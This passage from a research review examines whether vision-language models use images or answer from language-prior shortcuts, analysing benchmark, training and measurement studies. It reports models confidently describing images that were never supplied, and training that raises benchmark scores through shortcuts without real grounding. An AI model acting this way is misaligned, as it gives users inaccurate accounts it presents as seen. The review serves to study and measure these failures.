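Whether blind ability explains high scores also depends on the questions. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested six open models with and without images, using 540 images and their original questions from 21 public benchmarks. The models, all with 11 billion parameters or fewer, scored between 40% and 69% with the images but only 5% to 9% without them. Each lost at least three-quarters of its accuracy, so blind ability can explain very little of the gap between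 the best and the worst. Some of the low scores may come from models declining to answer without an image, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did without video. Singla and colleagues did not run this test on the stronger proprietary models, which probably have the most background knowledge.

### Concept hacking

Counterfactual pairs test more directly whether a model uses the image it is given. *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao et al., 2025) uses one such test, concept hacking, to argue that larger models rely on shortcuts instead of understanding.

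The CoreCognition benchmark has 1,503 questions about 12 abilities that people develop early in life, such as knowing that a hidden object still exists. People averaged 87.0%, and the best of the 230 models tested, OpenAI's o1, averaged 74.9%. Many models did well on abilities that children acquire later and badly on ones they acquire earlier. GPT-4o scored 96.9% on questions about using tools but only 43.1% on questions about what another person can see. People scored about 92% on both.

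Accuracy on seven of the nine early abilities rose significantly less with model size than accuracy on the late ones did, and accuracy on seeing from another person's viewpoint fell. Li and colleagues suspect that models succeed on the later abilities by matching patterns in their training data. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because two models of nearly the same size, Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion parameters and InternVL3 with 78 billion, scored 28.9% and 70.8% on questions about another person's viewpoint.

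Concept hacking tests directly whether models rely on shortcuts by pairing 45 CoreCognition items with altered versions that have the opposite answer. Li and colleagues interpret the four possible outcomes as follows.

| Original item | Altered item | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Core knowledge |
| Correct | Wrong | Shortcut |
| Wrong | Correct | Core deficit |
| Wrong | Wrong | Core deficit |

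In one pair, a bridge only appears to narrow in the original image but actually narrows in the altered one. A model that accounts for perspective and the details of the image should get both right. A model that has learned to answer such questions with "it only looks narrower" will get the original right and the altered version wrong. A model that treats distant objects as actually thinner will get the original wrong and the altered version right, so the third outcome counts as a deficit even though one answer is correct.

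GPT-4o answered incorrectly about the altered bridge image. It explained that "the converging lines of the bridge create an illusion of decreasing width", which would have been a good answer for the original image.

Across all the pairs, some models did well on the original items but worse than chance on the altered ones, which suggests they rely heavily on shortcuts. Others did the opposite. Most were above chance on both versions but well below people, and almost none matched people in being roughly as accurate on one version as on the other. Li and colleagues conclude that making models larger doesn't in itself improve their core knowledge, and instead increases shortcut-taking or makes the deficits persist.

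The data support the first half of that conclusion well but don't establish the second. The paper notes that susceptibility to concept hacking "does not correlate straightforwardly with model size" or with performance on CoreCognition. Many of the models that relied on shortcuts were small and weak, but some were among the largest and best, including GPT-4o. Greater size evidently doesn't eliminate the problem, but that doesn't mean it makes the problem worse. The evidence better fits the weaker conclusion of an earlier workshop paper, *Evaluating Multi-Modal Language Models Through Concept Hacking*, which tested 209 models on 45 pairs and concluded only that scaling neither gives models core knowledge nor reduces their reliance on shortcuts.

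The stronger claim is also very broad, because "shortcut-taking or core deficits" covers three of the four possible outcomes. Any larger model that gets at least one item in a pair wrong fits the claim. Ideal and opportunistic evolution differ specifically on the second outcome, in which a model gets the original right and the altered version wrong. To support opportunistic evolution, Li and colleagues would need to show that this outcome becomes more common as models get larger or more accurate.

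Chance could produce many of the individual results. A model that guessed at random between two options would get the "shortcut" outcome on a quarter of the pairs. With only 45 items of each kind, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so a small gap between two models is weak evidence of a real difference.

A model can also fail the altered item because its visual perception is poor. To detect that the bridge really tapers, it has to judge whether the sides converge more than perspective would explain. A model that handles perspective correctly might still be unable to measure the extra convergence, and it would then give the same answers as a model that relies on a shortcut.

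*Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation* includes a way to tell these explanations apart. It tests models on software diagrams whose arrows match or contradict the names, and on neutral versions that replace the names with initials so that background knowledge doesn't help. InternVL3.5 read the direction of the arrows correctly in only 12.4% of the neutral diagrams at 4 billion parameters and 49.2% at 8 billion, while always answering "true" would have scored 50%. Both models also did badly on reversed arrows, but they could hardly read arrows at all, so the apparent finding that larger InternVL3.5 models rely more on background knowledge is largely an artefact.

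Among models that could read the arrows, the more capable ones often did better when the image contradicted prior knowledge. On diagrams with one reversed arrow, Qwen3's score rose from 32.2% at 4 billion parameters to 80.3% at 32 billion. GPT-5.4 Mini scored 98.0% on normal diagrams and 88.0% on reversed ones, while the full GPT-5.4 scored about 91% on both. The instructions helped by explaining the notation and telling the models to disregard prior knowledge about the names.

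The advantage was less consistent on diagrams with three classes and every arrow reversed. GPT-5.4 still scored 86.1%, against 65.4% for the Mini version, but the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 fell to 32.2%, slightly below the smallest Qwen3. Larger diagrams are harder to read and also give models more chances to rely on the names, so poor vision may explain part of the fall. Still, a model that uses the image in easy cases may rely on its language prior in harder ones.

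### Training on questions that need the video

If models learn shortcuts from training questions that allow them, removing those questions should make the models use the video more. Zhang and colleagues tested this with Video-R1-260K, a popular training set of about 263,000 questions about videos and images. They discarded the 30.9% of questions that GPT-5-mini could answer without visual input, then used the remaining 182,000 to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training reinforces those that earn a reward.

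The table shows average accuracy on the three video benchmarks, in percent. The models received either 16 or 64 frames from each video. "Video-dependent" questions are those that GPT-5-mini could not answer without seeing the video.

| Model | All questions, 16 frames | All questions, 64 frames | Video-dependent, 16 frames | Video-dependent, 64 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 54.6 | 57.2 | 42.9 | 46.3 |
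| Trained on the full set | 52.0 | 53.3 | 41.7 | 42.9 |
| Trained on the filtered set | 56.8 | 59.5 | 45.2 | 47.9 |

The model trained on the filtered set did better in every column than the one trained on the full set, despite having fewer questions. Going from 16 to 64 frames raised accuracy on video-dependent questions by 3.4 points for the original model and 2.7 for the filtered model, but only 1.2 for the full-set model. Training on questions that didn't need the video may have weakened the model's ability to use extra visual information. Filtered training seems to have avoided this damage more than it taught the model to use additional frames.

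It is less clear that the filtered training reduced reliance on shortcuts compared with the original model. If it had, we would expect the model to improve most on the video-dependent questions. With 32 frames it improved more on these than on questions overall (3.2 points against 2.4), but with 16 frames the improvements were almost equal, and with 64 it improved less on the video-dependent questions (1.6 against 2.3). Stricter filtering, which left 148,000 training questions instead of 161,000, also produced worse results, possibly because the training set had become less varied.

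Zhang and colleagues also compared the models' written reasoning. The filtered model referred to the video more often, while the full-set model tended to go through the answer options one by one, even on a structural engineering question that both answered correctly. But a model can refer to the video without using it. One of their examples of grounded reasoning begins "Since the video is likely discussing the pelvis", which a model could have written from the question alone.

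The comparison between the two training sets may not be entirely fair. The full-set scores come from Video-R1, an existing model that was also trained to imitate written solutions before reinforcement learning. About two-thirds of its deficit against the filtered model at 64 frames comes from MMVU, where it scored 53.2% against 65.6%. A version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained only by imitation also fell from 62.6% to 55.4% on MMVU. Much of the deficit may therefore come from the imitation stage rather than from the questions that can be answered without visual input.

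Even if the questions caused this result, it would not be an example of opportunistic evolution, which requires that training make a model both more accurate and more reliant on shortcuts. The model trained on the set with more shortcuts became less accurate than it had been before, including on MMVU, where models do especially well without the video.

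## How training can raise accuracy and shortcut use together

Training makes a model more likely to give answers that earn a low loss or a high reward. If the model can only get those answers by using the image, training should teach it to do so, as ideal evolution assumes. If the question's wording is often enough to get them, training may strengthen the language prior instead, and accuracy will still rise on any test where the same cues work. Researchers have proposed several ways this could happen, but some of the evidence comes from small networks or from measurements that are hard to interpret. The most relevant evidence concerns reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer.

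### Learning from the easier input first

An early explanation was that a network trained on two kinds of input comes to rely on the one it learns from faster and doesn't learn to use the other. Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) called this the greedy learner hypothesis in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*. They tested it on small classifiers with a separate branch for each input, not on models that answer questions in text.

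The researchers measured how much each branch relied on the other input by cutting off the information it received from that input and recording what fraction of its accuracy the branch lost. One network recognised hand gestures from colour and depth video. Its colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy without depth information, while its depth branch lost only 1% without colour information.

To check whether the network's design could cause such an imbalance, the researchers also trained networks on two identical copies of one input. The imbalance in these networks averaged about zero over many runs, so neither branch had a built-in advantage. With two different inputs, it averaged between 0.1 and 0.4 on the three datasets, on a scale where 1 means that only one input contributes.

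The damage was greatest on an artificial dataset that showed each handwritten digit twice, once in grey and once in colour. The colour predicted the digit well in training but poorly in testing. A network that received only the grey images scored 99%, while one that received both scored 45%. When the researchers gave extra training to whichever input the network was underusing, the score rose to 91%. On the two more realistic datasets, the same method added at most 1.3 points.

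If the test colours had matched the training colours, the network would probably have scored well and nobody would have noticed the problem. The hypothesis may also apply to current multimodal models, whose language model has already learned a great deal before it receives any images. *MLLMs are Deeply Affected by Modality Bias* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) lists unequal learning speeds and stronger language components among the causes of over-reliance on text. But the vision encoder has usually been trained beforehand too, so the 2022 results are only an analogy.

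### Why questions answerable from text teach little about images

The usual loss function gives a more general reason. In supervised training, the loss on an item is

$$L = -\log p(y \mid v, t),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer $y$, given the image $v$ and the text $t$. Before the model converts its scores for the possible answers into probabilities, the correct answer has a score $z_y$, and

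$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = -(1 - p).$$

So the pressure to change is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. If the model assigns equal probability to four colours for the London bus, $p$ is 0.25 and the pressure is 0.75. If the wording of the question alone is enough to raise the probability of "red" to 0.98, the pressure is 0.02, about 37 times weaker. This factor scales everything the model could learn from the question, including how to find the bus.

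The rarer the exceptions to a pattern in the training data, the less a model can gain by learning to use the photographs. Suppose that 98 of every 100 buses in the training set are red and two are white. A model that ignores the photographs does best by giving "red" a probability of 0.98, which leaves an average loss of about 0.10. Perfect use of the photographs would reduce the loss to zero, so the model can gain at most 0.10 by learning to use them. If every bus were red, it would gain nothing. If four colours were equally common, it could gain up to 1.39, about fourteen times as much as in the first case.

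Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Staying VIGILant*, make a similar argument about direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta m),$$

where $m$ measures how far training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as $m$ rises. If the preferred response is also the more plausible one from the text alone, the model can raise $m$ by strengthening its language prior, and the loss falls just as much as if it had learned to use the image.

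This explains why training can lead a model to neglect the image, but it doesn't show whether the neglect grows with capability. Zheng and colleagues' own results are mixed. They tested two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on MMMU-Pro questions, with either the real image or a plain white one. The figures are percentages for answers without written reasoning, and the visual gains are calculated from them.

| Version of the test | Model | Real image | White image | Visual gain (points) |
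|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 7B | 48.3 | 34.9 | 13.4 |
| Four options | 32B | 57.8 | 40.2 | 17.6 |
| Ten options | 7B | 37.6 | 21.7 | 15.8 |
| Ten options | 32B | 43.9 | 28.3 | 15.6 |

The larger model was more accurate than the smaller one both with and without the image. With four answer options, the image also improved the larger model's accuracy more, but with ten options, its lead was greater without the image than with it. When the models reasoned in writing before answering, the image helped the larger model more in both the four-option and ten-option versions.

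### Competition between shortcuts and reliable features

The gradient argument treats each training example separately, but examples also compete, because every update changes the same network. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) model this competition as a game in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*. They distinguish a core feature, which always indicates the right answer, from a shortcut feature, which is easy to learn but sometimes wrong. They assume that a separate part of the network handles each feature. Each training example is a player whose strategy is to push the network toward either the core feature or the shortcut. Its payoff is how much its own loss falls after an update, and strategies with higher payoffs become more common.

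The table applies their payoff formula to a network that has learned much of the shortcut and little of the core feature. It uses an illustrative value of 0.5 for the strength of interference between the two parts.

| Strategy of the example | Payoff if the update strengthens the core feature | Payoff if the update strengthens the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 1.18 | −0.59 |
| Shortcut | 0.30 | 0.59 |

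All the examples would do best if they all pushed toward the core feature. But if they are evenly split, a core example averages 0.30 and a shortcut example 0.44, so the shortcut spreads. In this setup, the core feature spreads only if more than 57% of the examples already push toward it.

Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a network eventually relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature if each update averages over the whole training set, but more on the core feature if each update uses a small random batch. Roughly, this is because core examples sometimes form a majority within a batch even when they are a minority overall, which favours the core feature in that update. They also find that randomness in the updates, which smaller batches increase, reduces reliance on the shortcut, while noise in the data can increase it because some of the network's learning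 goes into memorising the noise.

One test of the theory used coloured digits, with colour matching the label 90% of the time. Full-batch and small-batch training both reached 100% accuracy on the training set. On new items with the same colour pattern, the full-batch network scored 97.1% and the small-batch network 98.1%. Ordinary accuracy scores would therefore barely distinguish the two networks, although the internal responses of one separated the items by colour and those of the other by digit.

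The theory doesn't carry over directly to multimodal models. It seems to predict that training in batches removes shortcuts, but developers already train these models in batches and the shortcuts remain. Li and colleagues give two reasons why a network may still rely on the shortcut over the core feature. The core feature's advantage shrinks as the network reduces its loss in other ways, and a network that learns too much of the shortcut early may be unable to unlearn it. Their analysis also covers only supervised learning.

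### Attention to text

Another proposed mechanism is that models attend too little to images. As a language model produces an answer, it gives different weights to information from earlier parts of the sequence, and these weights are called attention. In *When Language Overrules*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on MMMU-Pro and found that, in its last layers, a piece of text received on average 33 times as much attention as a piece of the image. The image as a whole still received 54% of the attention because it consisted of far more pieces.

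Across the 7-, 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, the ratio rose from 21 to 55 to 92 in the middle layers but fell from 33 to 26 to 24 in the last layers, so it doesn't show whether larger models attend less to images.

The ratio also depends on how many pieces the input has. When Wu and colleagues repeated an audio input, which added no information, the ratio in the last layers rose from 1.2 to 6.7 with five repetitions and 8.7 with ten. They also removed 90% of the image pieces from an older model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, keeping those that seemed most informative. Its ratio fell from 15.6 to 3.5, but its accuracy hardly changed (33.2% before and 33.7% after).

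A model can also use the image while giving high attention to text. Removing the image cut LLaVA's accuracy from 30% to 10% on the items where it favoured text most strongly, but raised it from 15% to 20% on those where it favoured text least. The model may have needed only a few pieces of the image on the items where it favoured text most, although Wu and colleagues conclude that it neglects images when it needs them most. They acknowledge that their measures are not causal, and this experiment is a good reason not to treat attention as a measure of reliance.

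### Rewarding only the final answer

Many developers now train models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several responses to a question, and a program gives a reward of 1 to those with the right final answer and 0 to the others. A common method then compares each response with the rest of its group. As *MIRL* (2026) sets out, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s},$$

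where $r_i$ is its reward and $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Suppose three of five responses to the bus question are right. Each right response has an advantage of 0.82 and each wrong one −1.22. If one of the right responses identified the bus in the photograph and the other two relied on general knowledge, training reinforces all three equally. *Structured Role-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) includes a real case from geometry where a model misread expressions for side lengths as angles but still reached the correct answer.

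If all the responses are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison. This is common. *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (2026) reports an experiment on geometry problems in which every advantage was zero in 846 of 2,048 groups. Training on a question that the model always answers correctly from the text therefore wastes effort but does no other harm. Questions on which a text-based guess works only some of the time are risky, because training makes the successful guesses more common.

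Some training methods reward responses for agreeing with one another rather than for matching an answer key. *Same Answer, Different Evidence* (2026) points out that responses based on prior knowledge then get the same reward as those based on the image. A strong language prior could even cause the responses to agree.

#### The medical study

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) looked for this problem in medical models. They compared three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B: the original, one trained with reinforcement learning on text-only medical questions, and one trained the same way on medical questions with images. Each version answered 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, with the right image, a blank one, or one from another item. Image sensitivity is the share of answers that changed when the model received the other item's image. All figures are percentages.

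| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy with a blank image | Accuracy with another item's image | Image sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 56.5 | 43.5 | 43.8 | 48.2 |
| Text questions | 56.2 | 44.8 | 45.8 | 50.0 |
| Questions with images | 58.8 | 46.3 | 48.8 | 39.8 |

The version trained with images had the highest accuracy and the lowest image sensitivity. However, it gave nine more correct answers out of 400 than the original, a difference that could be chance. Sensitivity fell by more, although an answer may also stay the same because it is right for both images.

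The individual benchmarks are more informative than the averages. On PMC-VQA, which also supplied the training questions, accuracy rose from 50% to 57%, while accuracy with a blank image rose from 29% to 48%. The visual gain fell from 21 points to 9, a clear case of training that raised accuracy and made the image matter less. On VQA-RAD, by contrast, accuracy rose from 54% to 63% and accuracy with a blank image stayed at 44%, so the visual gain nearly doubled, even though image sensitivity fell from 43% to 29%. On the other two benchmarks, accuracy fell by 2 and 5 points.

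#### Training without the images

Models rewarded for correct answers can gain much of the same accuracy even when the images are removed from training, which suggests that much of the gain doesn't come from learning to use images. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry questions, then tested it with the real diagrams. Accuracy rose from 17.5% to 41.3% after training with the diagrams and to 30.0% after training with grey rectangles in their place. Training with grey rectangles gave about half of the improvement that training with diagrams did, and 78% of it for the 7-billion-parameter version.

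The models had presumably become better at reasoning from the visual information they could already extract. Guessing doesn't explain the result, because most of the improvement disappeared when Ye and colleagues removed the test diagrams as well, whichever way they had trained the model. Better answer formatting doesn't explain it either, since about half of the improvement also survived on questions for which the original model already gave a readable answer. Training can therefore raise accuracy without improving vision or encouraging shortcuts, a possibility that neither hypothesis allows for.

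Longer training weakened grounding. Ye and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model for 400 steps, using real diagrams throughout, and tested it on counterfactual pairs of plots in which it had to find a named point and read its coordinate. In two runs, accuracy on the geometry benchmark rose from 17.5% to 43.6% and 45.3%, while the share of pairs with both answers right fell from 45.5% to 40.7% and 41.3%. The drop was modest but occurred in both runs, and it could not be detected from the benchmark score.

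#### A sudden change in video

Shortcuts may also appear abruptly. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B on video questions with rewards for correct answers and proper formatting. At regular intervals, Xu shuffled the frames of test videos and recorded how many answers stayed the same. The share of unchanged answers was 75% to 78% for about the first 16 training steps, then rose to about 91% within roughly a dozen more. A run with a different random seed gave almost the same curve.

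Three-quarters of the early model's answers stayed the same when the frames were shuffled, so Xu's description of it as genuinely sensitive to the video is too generous. The test is also narrow, since a model can recognise a red car in frames that are out of order. The results are good evidence that the model came to rely less on the order of events, but they don't show that it stopped using the video.

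### Training that requires the image

The same kind of reward can improve grounding if the model can earn it only by using the image. Ye and colleagues generated plots of labelled points and asked questions such as "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" They drew two versions of each plot. In one pair, the lowest point moved from (−1, −1) to (6, −1), so the same question had a different answer. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model answered only 0.3% of these questions correctly without the plots.

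The researchers then trained the model with an ordinary reward for correct, properly formatted answers. On plots with 20 points, more than any it had trained on, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. When grey rectangles replaced the test plots, accuracy fell to zero. Training on grey rectangles produced almost no gain, even when the models were tested with real plots, whereas it had produced most of the improvement on ordinary geometry questions. Adding captions that gave away the answers to the training questions cut the gain by nearly two-thirds. The skill also carried over to plot-reading tasks built independently of the training set. Coordinate plots are much simpler than photographs, though, and ruling out every shortcut is harder in natural images. Filtering out video questions that a model could answer without seeing the video, as in the Video-R1 experiment, is a rougher way to rule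 out shortcuts.

#### Comparing answers with and without the image

Another approach is to change the loss. Xiao and colleagues' method, VIGIL, uses counterfactual visual alignment. It runs the model twice on each training item, once normally and once with the connections from text to image blocked. It then measures

$$\log \frac{p(y \mid v, t)}{p(y \mid \text{blocked image}, t)}.$$

If the model gives "red" a probability of 0.98 with the photograph and 0.97 without it, the natural log of the ratio of the two probabilities is only 0.01. If the probability without the photograph is 0.25, the log ratio is 1.37. An added term in the loss encourages a larger difference between the two runs and has less weight on items where the difference is already large.

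VIGIL's advantage over DPO was largest on questions that depended most on the image. Xiao and colleagues asked whether an object was in a picture, and grouped the questions by how much a model's predictions changed without the image. On the questions that depended least on the image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 88.5 with DPO and 89.2 with VIGIL. On those that depended most, it scored 78.2 with DPO and 87.5 with VIGIL. On a separate test of locating described objects, the model scored 45.2% before preference training, 44.8% after DPO and 49.5% after VIGIL.

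The localisation result matters because a model could satisfy the added term without using images any better, just by becoming less confident when it has no image. That would lower its blind accuracy and make it appear more grounded, but wouldn't help it find objects.

VIGIL's advantage over DPO was also somewhat greater in the 72-billion-parameter model (5.3 points against 4.1 on a hard version of the object questions).

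#### Rewarding perception and penalising shortcuts

Developers can also reward the steps before the final answer. *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) adds checkable questions about what the image contains. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) found that perception errors caused 67% of failures in models rewarded only for their final answers, and that its training objective reduced these errors by 30.5%.

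Penalties need more care. In further runs, Xu penalized the model whenever its correct answer stayed the same after the frames were shuffled.

| Strength of penalty | Accuracy (%) | Answers unchanged by shuffling (%) | Correct answers that changed with shuffling (% of all items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82 | 91 | 4 |
| 1 | 61 | 67 | 14 |
| 2 | 55 | 48 | 17 |

The last column, calculated from Xu's figures, suggests that the model did learn to use the order of events more. In Xu's interpretation, accuracy fell because shortcuts no longer inflated it.

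The reward formula suggests a less favourable explanation for the lost accuracy. At a penalty strength of 1, a correct, properly formatted answer that stays the same when the frames are reordered earns 0, while a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. The order of the frames shouldn't affect the answer to a question about the colour of a car, so the model earns more by getting it wrong. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore have come from legitimate answers rather than shortcuts.

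The penalty's effect also depended on when Xu introduced it. The share of unchanged answers fell to 60% after 50 steps when the penalty came before the sudden rise in such answers, but stayed between 78% and 88% when it came after. This result fits Li and colleagues' suggestion that a shortcut becomes hard to unlearn, but it comes from a single model.

### Which conditions favour which hypothesis

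Whether accuracy and shortcut use rise together depends largely on where the shortcut works.

- If it works in both training and testing, they can rise together. The medical model's results on PMC-VQA are the clearest example.
- If it works in training but not in testing, reliance on it can rise while accuracy suffers. This happened with the coloured digits in 2022.
- If it rarely works in training, ordinary rewards can teach the model to use the image, as they did with the coordinate plots.

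Opportunistic evolution is therefore most likely when developers train on questions similar to those in the benchmarks and reward only the final answer. Ideal evolution is more likely when the training questions include enough white buses, or when the loss or reward depends directly on the image.

The effect of capability is less certain. Relative to training with real diagrams, training on grey rectangles helped Ye and colleagues' larger model more than their smaller one. Yet training with real diagrams improved the larger model's grounding by 3.5 points and barely changed the smaller model's. The amount of training also matters. In the 400-step runs, the smaller model's grounding improved slightly, then fell below its starting level, so the researchers could have found support for either hypothesis with the same model, questions and reward, depending on when they stopped training.

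## What counts as reliance on a shortcut, and how it is measured

Two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a better model relies more on shortcuts, because "reliance" can refer to three different quantities:

- Availability is the share of items that a model could answer correctly by a shortcut.
- Use is the share that it does answer by a shortcut when it has the image.
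- Cost is the accuracy it loses when the shortcut points to a wrong answer.

Availability tends to rise as models learn more about the world, which isn't a fault. The two hypotheses are mainly about use, which is the hardest of the three to observe. A model that checks the photograph of the London bus and a model that doesn't will both call a red bus red. Cost appears only when the bus is white and the model that doesn't check still calls it red.

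### Two routes to a correct answer

A small model makes the difference between these quantities easier to see. Suppose a system can solve a share $g$ of the items from the image. On the rest it falls back on a shortcut, which gives the right answer with probability $s$. Its full accuracy is

$$A = g + (1 - g)s.$$

Assume that the shortcut works equally often on items the system can and can't solve from the image, and equally often with and without the image. Then $s$ is its blind accuracy, the visual gain is $A - s = g(1 - s)$, and two ordinary test runs are enough to estimate $g$:

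$$g = \frac{A - s}{1 - s}.$$

Here are two invented systems, an older one and a newer one.

| | Older | Newer |
|---|---|---|
| Share solved from the image, $g$ | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Blind accuracy, $s$ | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Full accuracy, $A$ | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Visual gain | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Retention ratio | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Share of correct answers owed only to the shortcut | 48% | 27% |

The last row is $(1 - g)s/A$, or 0.28/0.58 for the older system and 0.22/0.82 for the newer one.

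The same two systems support either hypothesis, depending on the measure. Blind accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.55, which looks like opportunistic evolution. But the visual gain also rose, and the share of correct answers due only to the shortcut nearly halved, which looks like ideal evolution. The retention ratio barely changed.

Because the formula is symmetrical, with $g + (1 - g)s$ equal to $s + (1 - s)g$, a system that follows the shortcut wherever it works and uses the image only for the remaining items gets the same scores as one that tries the image first. The two differ only in how they answer the items that both routes would solve, which are 12% of all items for the older system and 33% for the newer one. If the shortcut handles those items, it accounts for $s/A$ of the correct answers, which is the retention ratio. The retention ratio is therefore an upper limit on the share of correct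 answers that come from the shortcut, and the last row of the table is a lower limit. The true share is between 48% and 69% for the older system and between 27% and 67% for the newer one. These ranges overlap, so we can't tell from full and blind accuracy which system uses shortcuts more.

How much accuracy a system loses when its shortcuts fail depends heavily on whether it tries the image or the shortcut first. Suppose someone changes the images so that every shortcut that used to work now gives a wrong answer. If the systems try the image first, the older one loses 28 points and the newer one 22. If they try the shortcut first, the older one loses 40 points and the newer one 55.

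The assumptions are also questionable. Items that are easy to answer from the image may also be easy to guess without it, in which case the formula underestimates $g$. With a full accuracy of 0.58 and a blind accuracy of 0.40, $g$ could be anywhere from 0.18, if no item can be solved both ways, to 0.58, if the image would have been enough for every correct answer.

#### Knowing or guessing

Researchers often use a simpler formula, in which a model either knows the answer or picks an option at random:

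$$A = k + (1 - k)c.$$

Here $k$ is the share of items the model can answer without guessing, and $c$ is the chance rate, such as 0.25 with four options. The earlier estimate that GPT-5 could work out about 47% of the answers on MMVU without the video uses this formula. The two-route model replaces $c$ with the observed blind accuracy. With four options, the simpler formula would put the invented systems' knowledge at 0.44 and 0.76 instead of 0.30 and 0.60, because it counts every informed guess as knowledge.

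Real models don't guess evenly, either. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested the language models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B by asking each text-only question eight times and measuring how often two wrong answers to the same question were identical. On a test with four options, wrong answers spread evenly over the three wrong options would match a third of the time. They matched 65% and 61% of the time when the models answered directly, and 77% and 74% when they reasoned first. A model that can't answer a question tends to repeat the same wrong answer, so its accuracy on such questions can be well below chance.

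Accuracy without images can also be well above chance when the question contains no real clue to the answer. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), three models without images answered "0" to every item of one task and "3" to every item of another. They scored 51% on the first and 43% on the second because those answers were common.

### Removing the image

*MIRAGE* tested how models respond when an image is missing and the prompt doesn't say so. It used 200 questions about images in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to number plates, and sent them as text alone to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, all of the models described the nonexistent images without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. Asked about the same missing microscope slide, GPT-5 identified kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle. Gemini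 3 Pro counted exactly 98 people in a missing image of a crowd. When the prompt told models to base their statements on the visual evidence, most of them described the missing images without expressing doubt 90% to 100% of the time.

GPT-5 judged which responses counted, so the rates may be somewhat too high. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* checked its own two automated judges against people and found that both overestimated how often models gave such answers.

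*MIRAGE* tested four models on six benchmarks with and without the images or video. Without them, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99% and were generally highest for the medical ones. The paper calls this percentage the mirage score. It is the same as the retention ratio, so under the two-route model it is an upper limit on shortcut use.

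It also claims that, in every case, the models' accuracy without the image was higher than the gain from adding the image. This is not true for Gemini 3 Pro on two benchmarks, according to the paper's own counts. The table covers MicroVQA (microscopy), MedXpertQA-MM (medical exams) and MMMU-Pro. Accuracies are in percent, gains are in percentage points, and the last column gives the result of the two-route formula.

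| Benchmark | Model | Full accuracy | Blind accuracy | Visual gain | Retention ratio | Estimated $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 17.7 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 18.6 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 36.7 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 21.6 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 16.7 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
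| | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 39.9 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 28.1 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 18.4 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 36.4 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

On all three benchmarks in *MIRAGE*, Gemini 3 Pro has the highest full accuracy and the lowest blind accuracy, as ideal evolution predicts. But blind accuracy rose from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro on the video benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues used. Although the prompts in *MIRAGE* required an answer, Gemini 3 Pro may have detected that the image was missing and declined to answer more often than its predecessor. Its low blind accuracy would then understate the shortcuts available to it.

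#### Telling the model that the image is missing

Blind accuracy also depends on the prompt. GPT-5.1 was less accurate when the prompt mentioned the missing image and asked for a guess. On MMMU-Pro, its accuracy fell in 23 of 30 subjects, rose in five and stayed the same in two.

The researchers suggest that the model has two ways of answering. When it is asked to guess, it relies on clues it can point to, such as an implausible option. When it behaves as if it had an image, it also uses hidden patterns in the benchmark and invents an image to match. They acknowledge that they infer this from the answers. A more mundane explanation is that the guessing prompt, which also asked for a reason, made the model more cautious. Under either explanation, developers who look for guessable questions by asking a model to guess will miss some of them.

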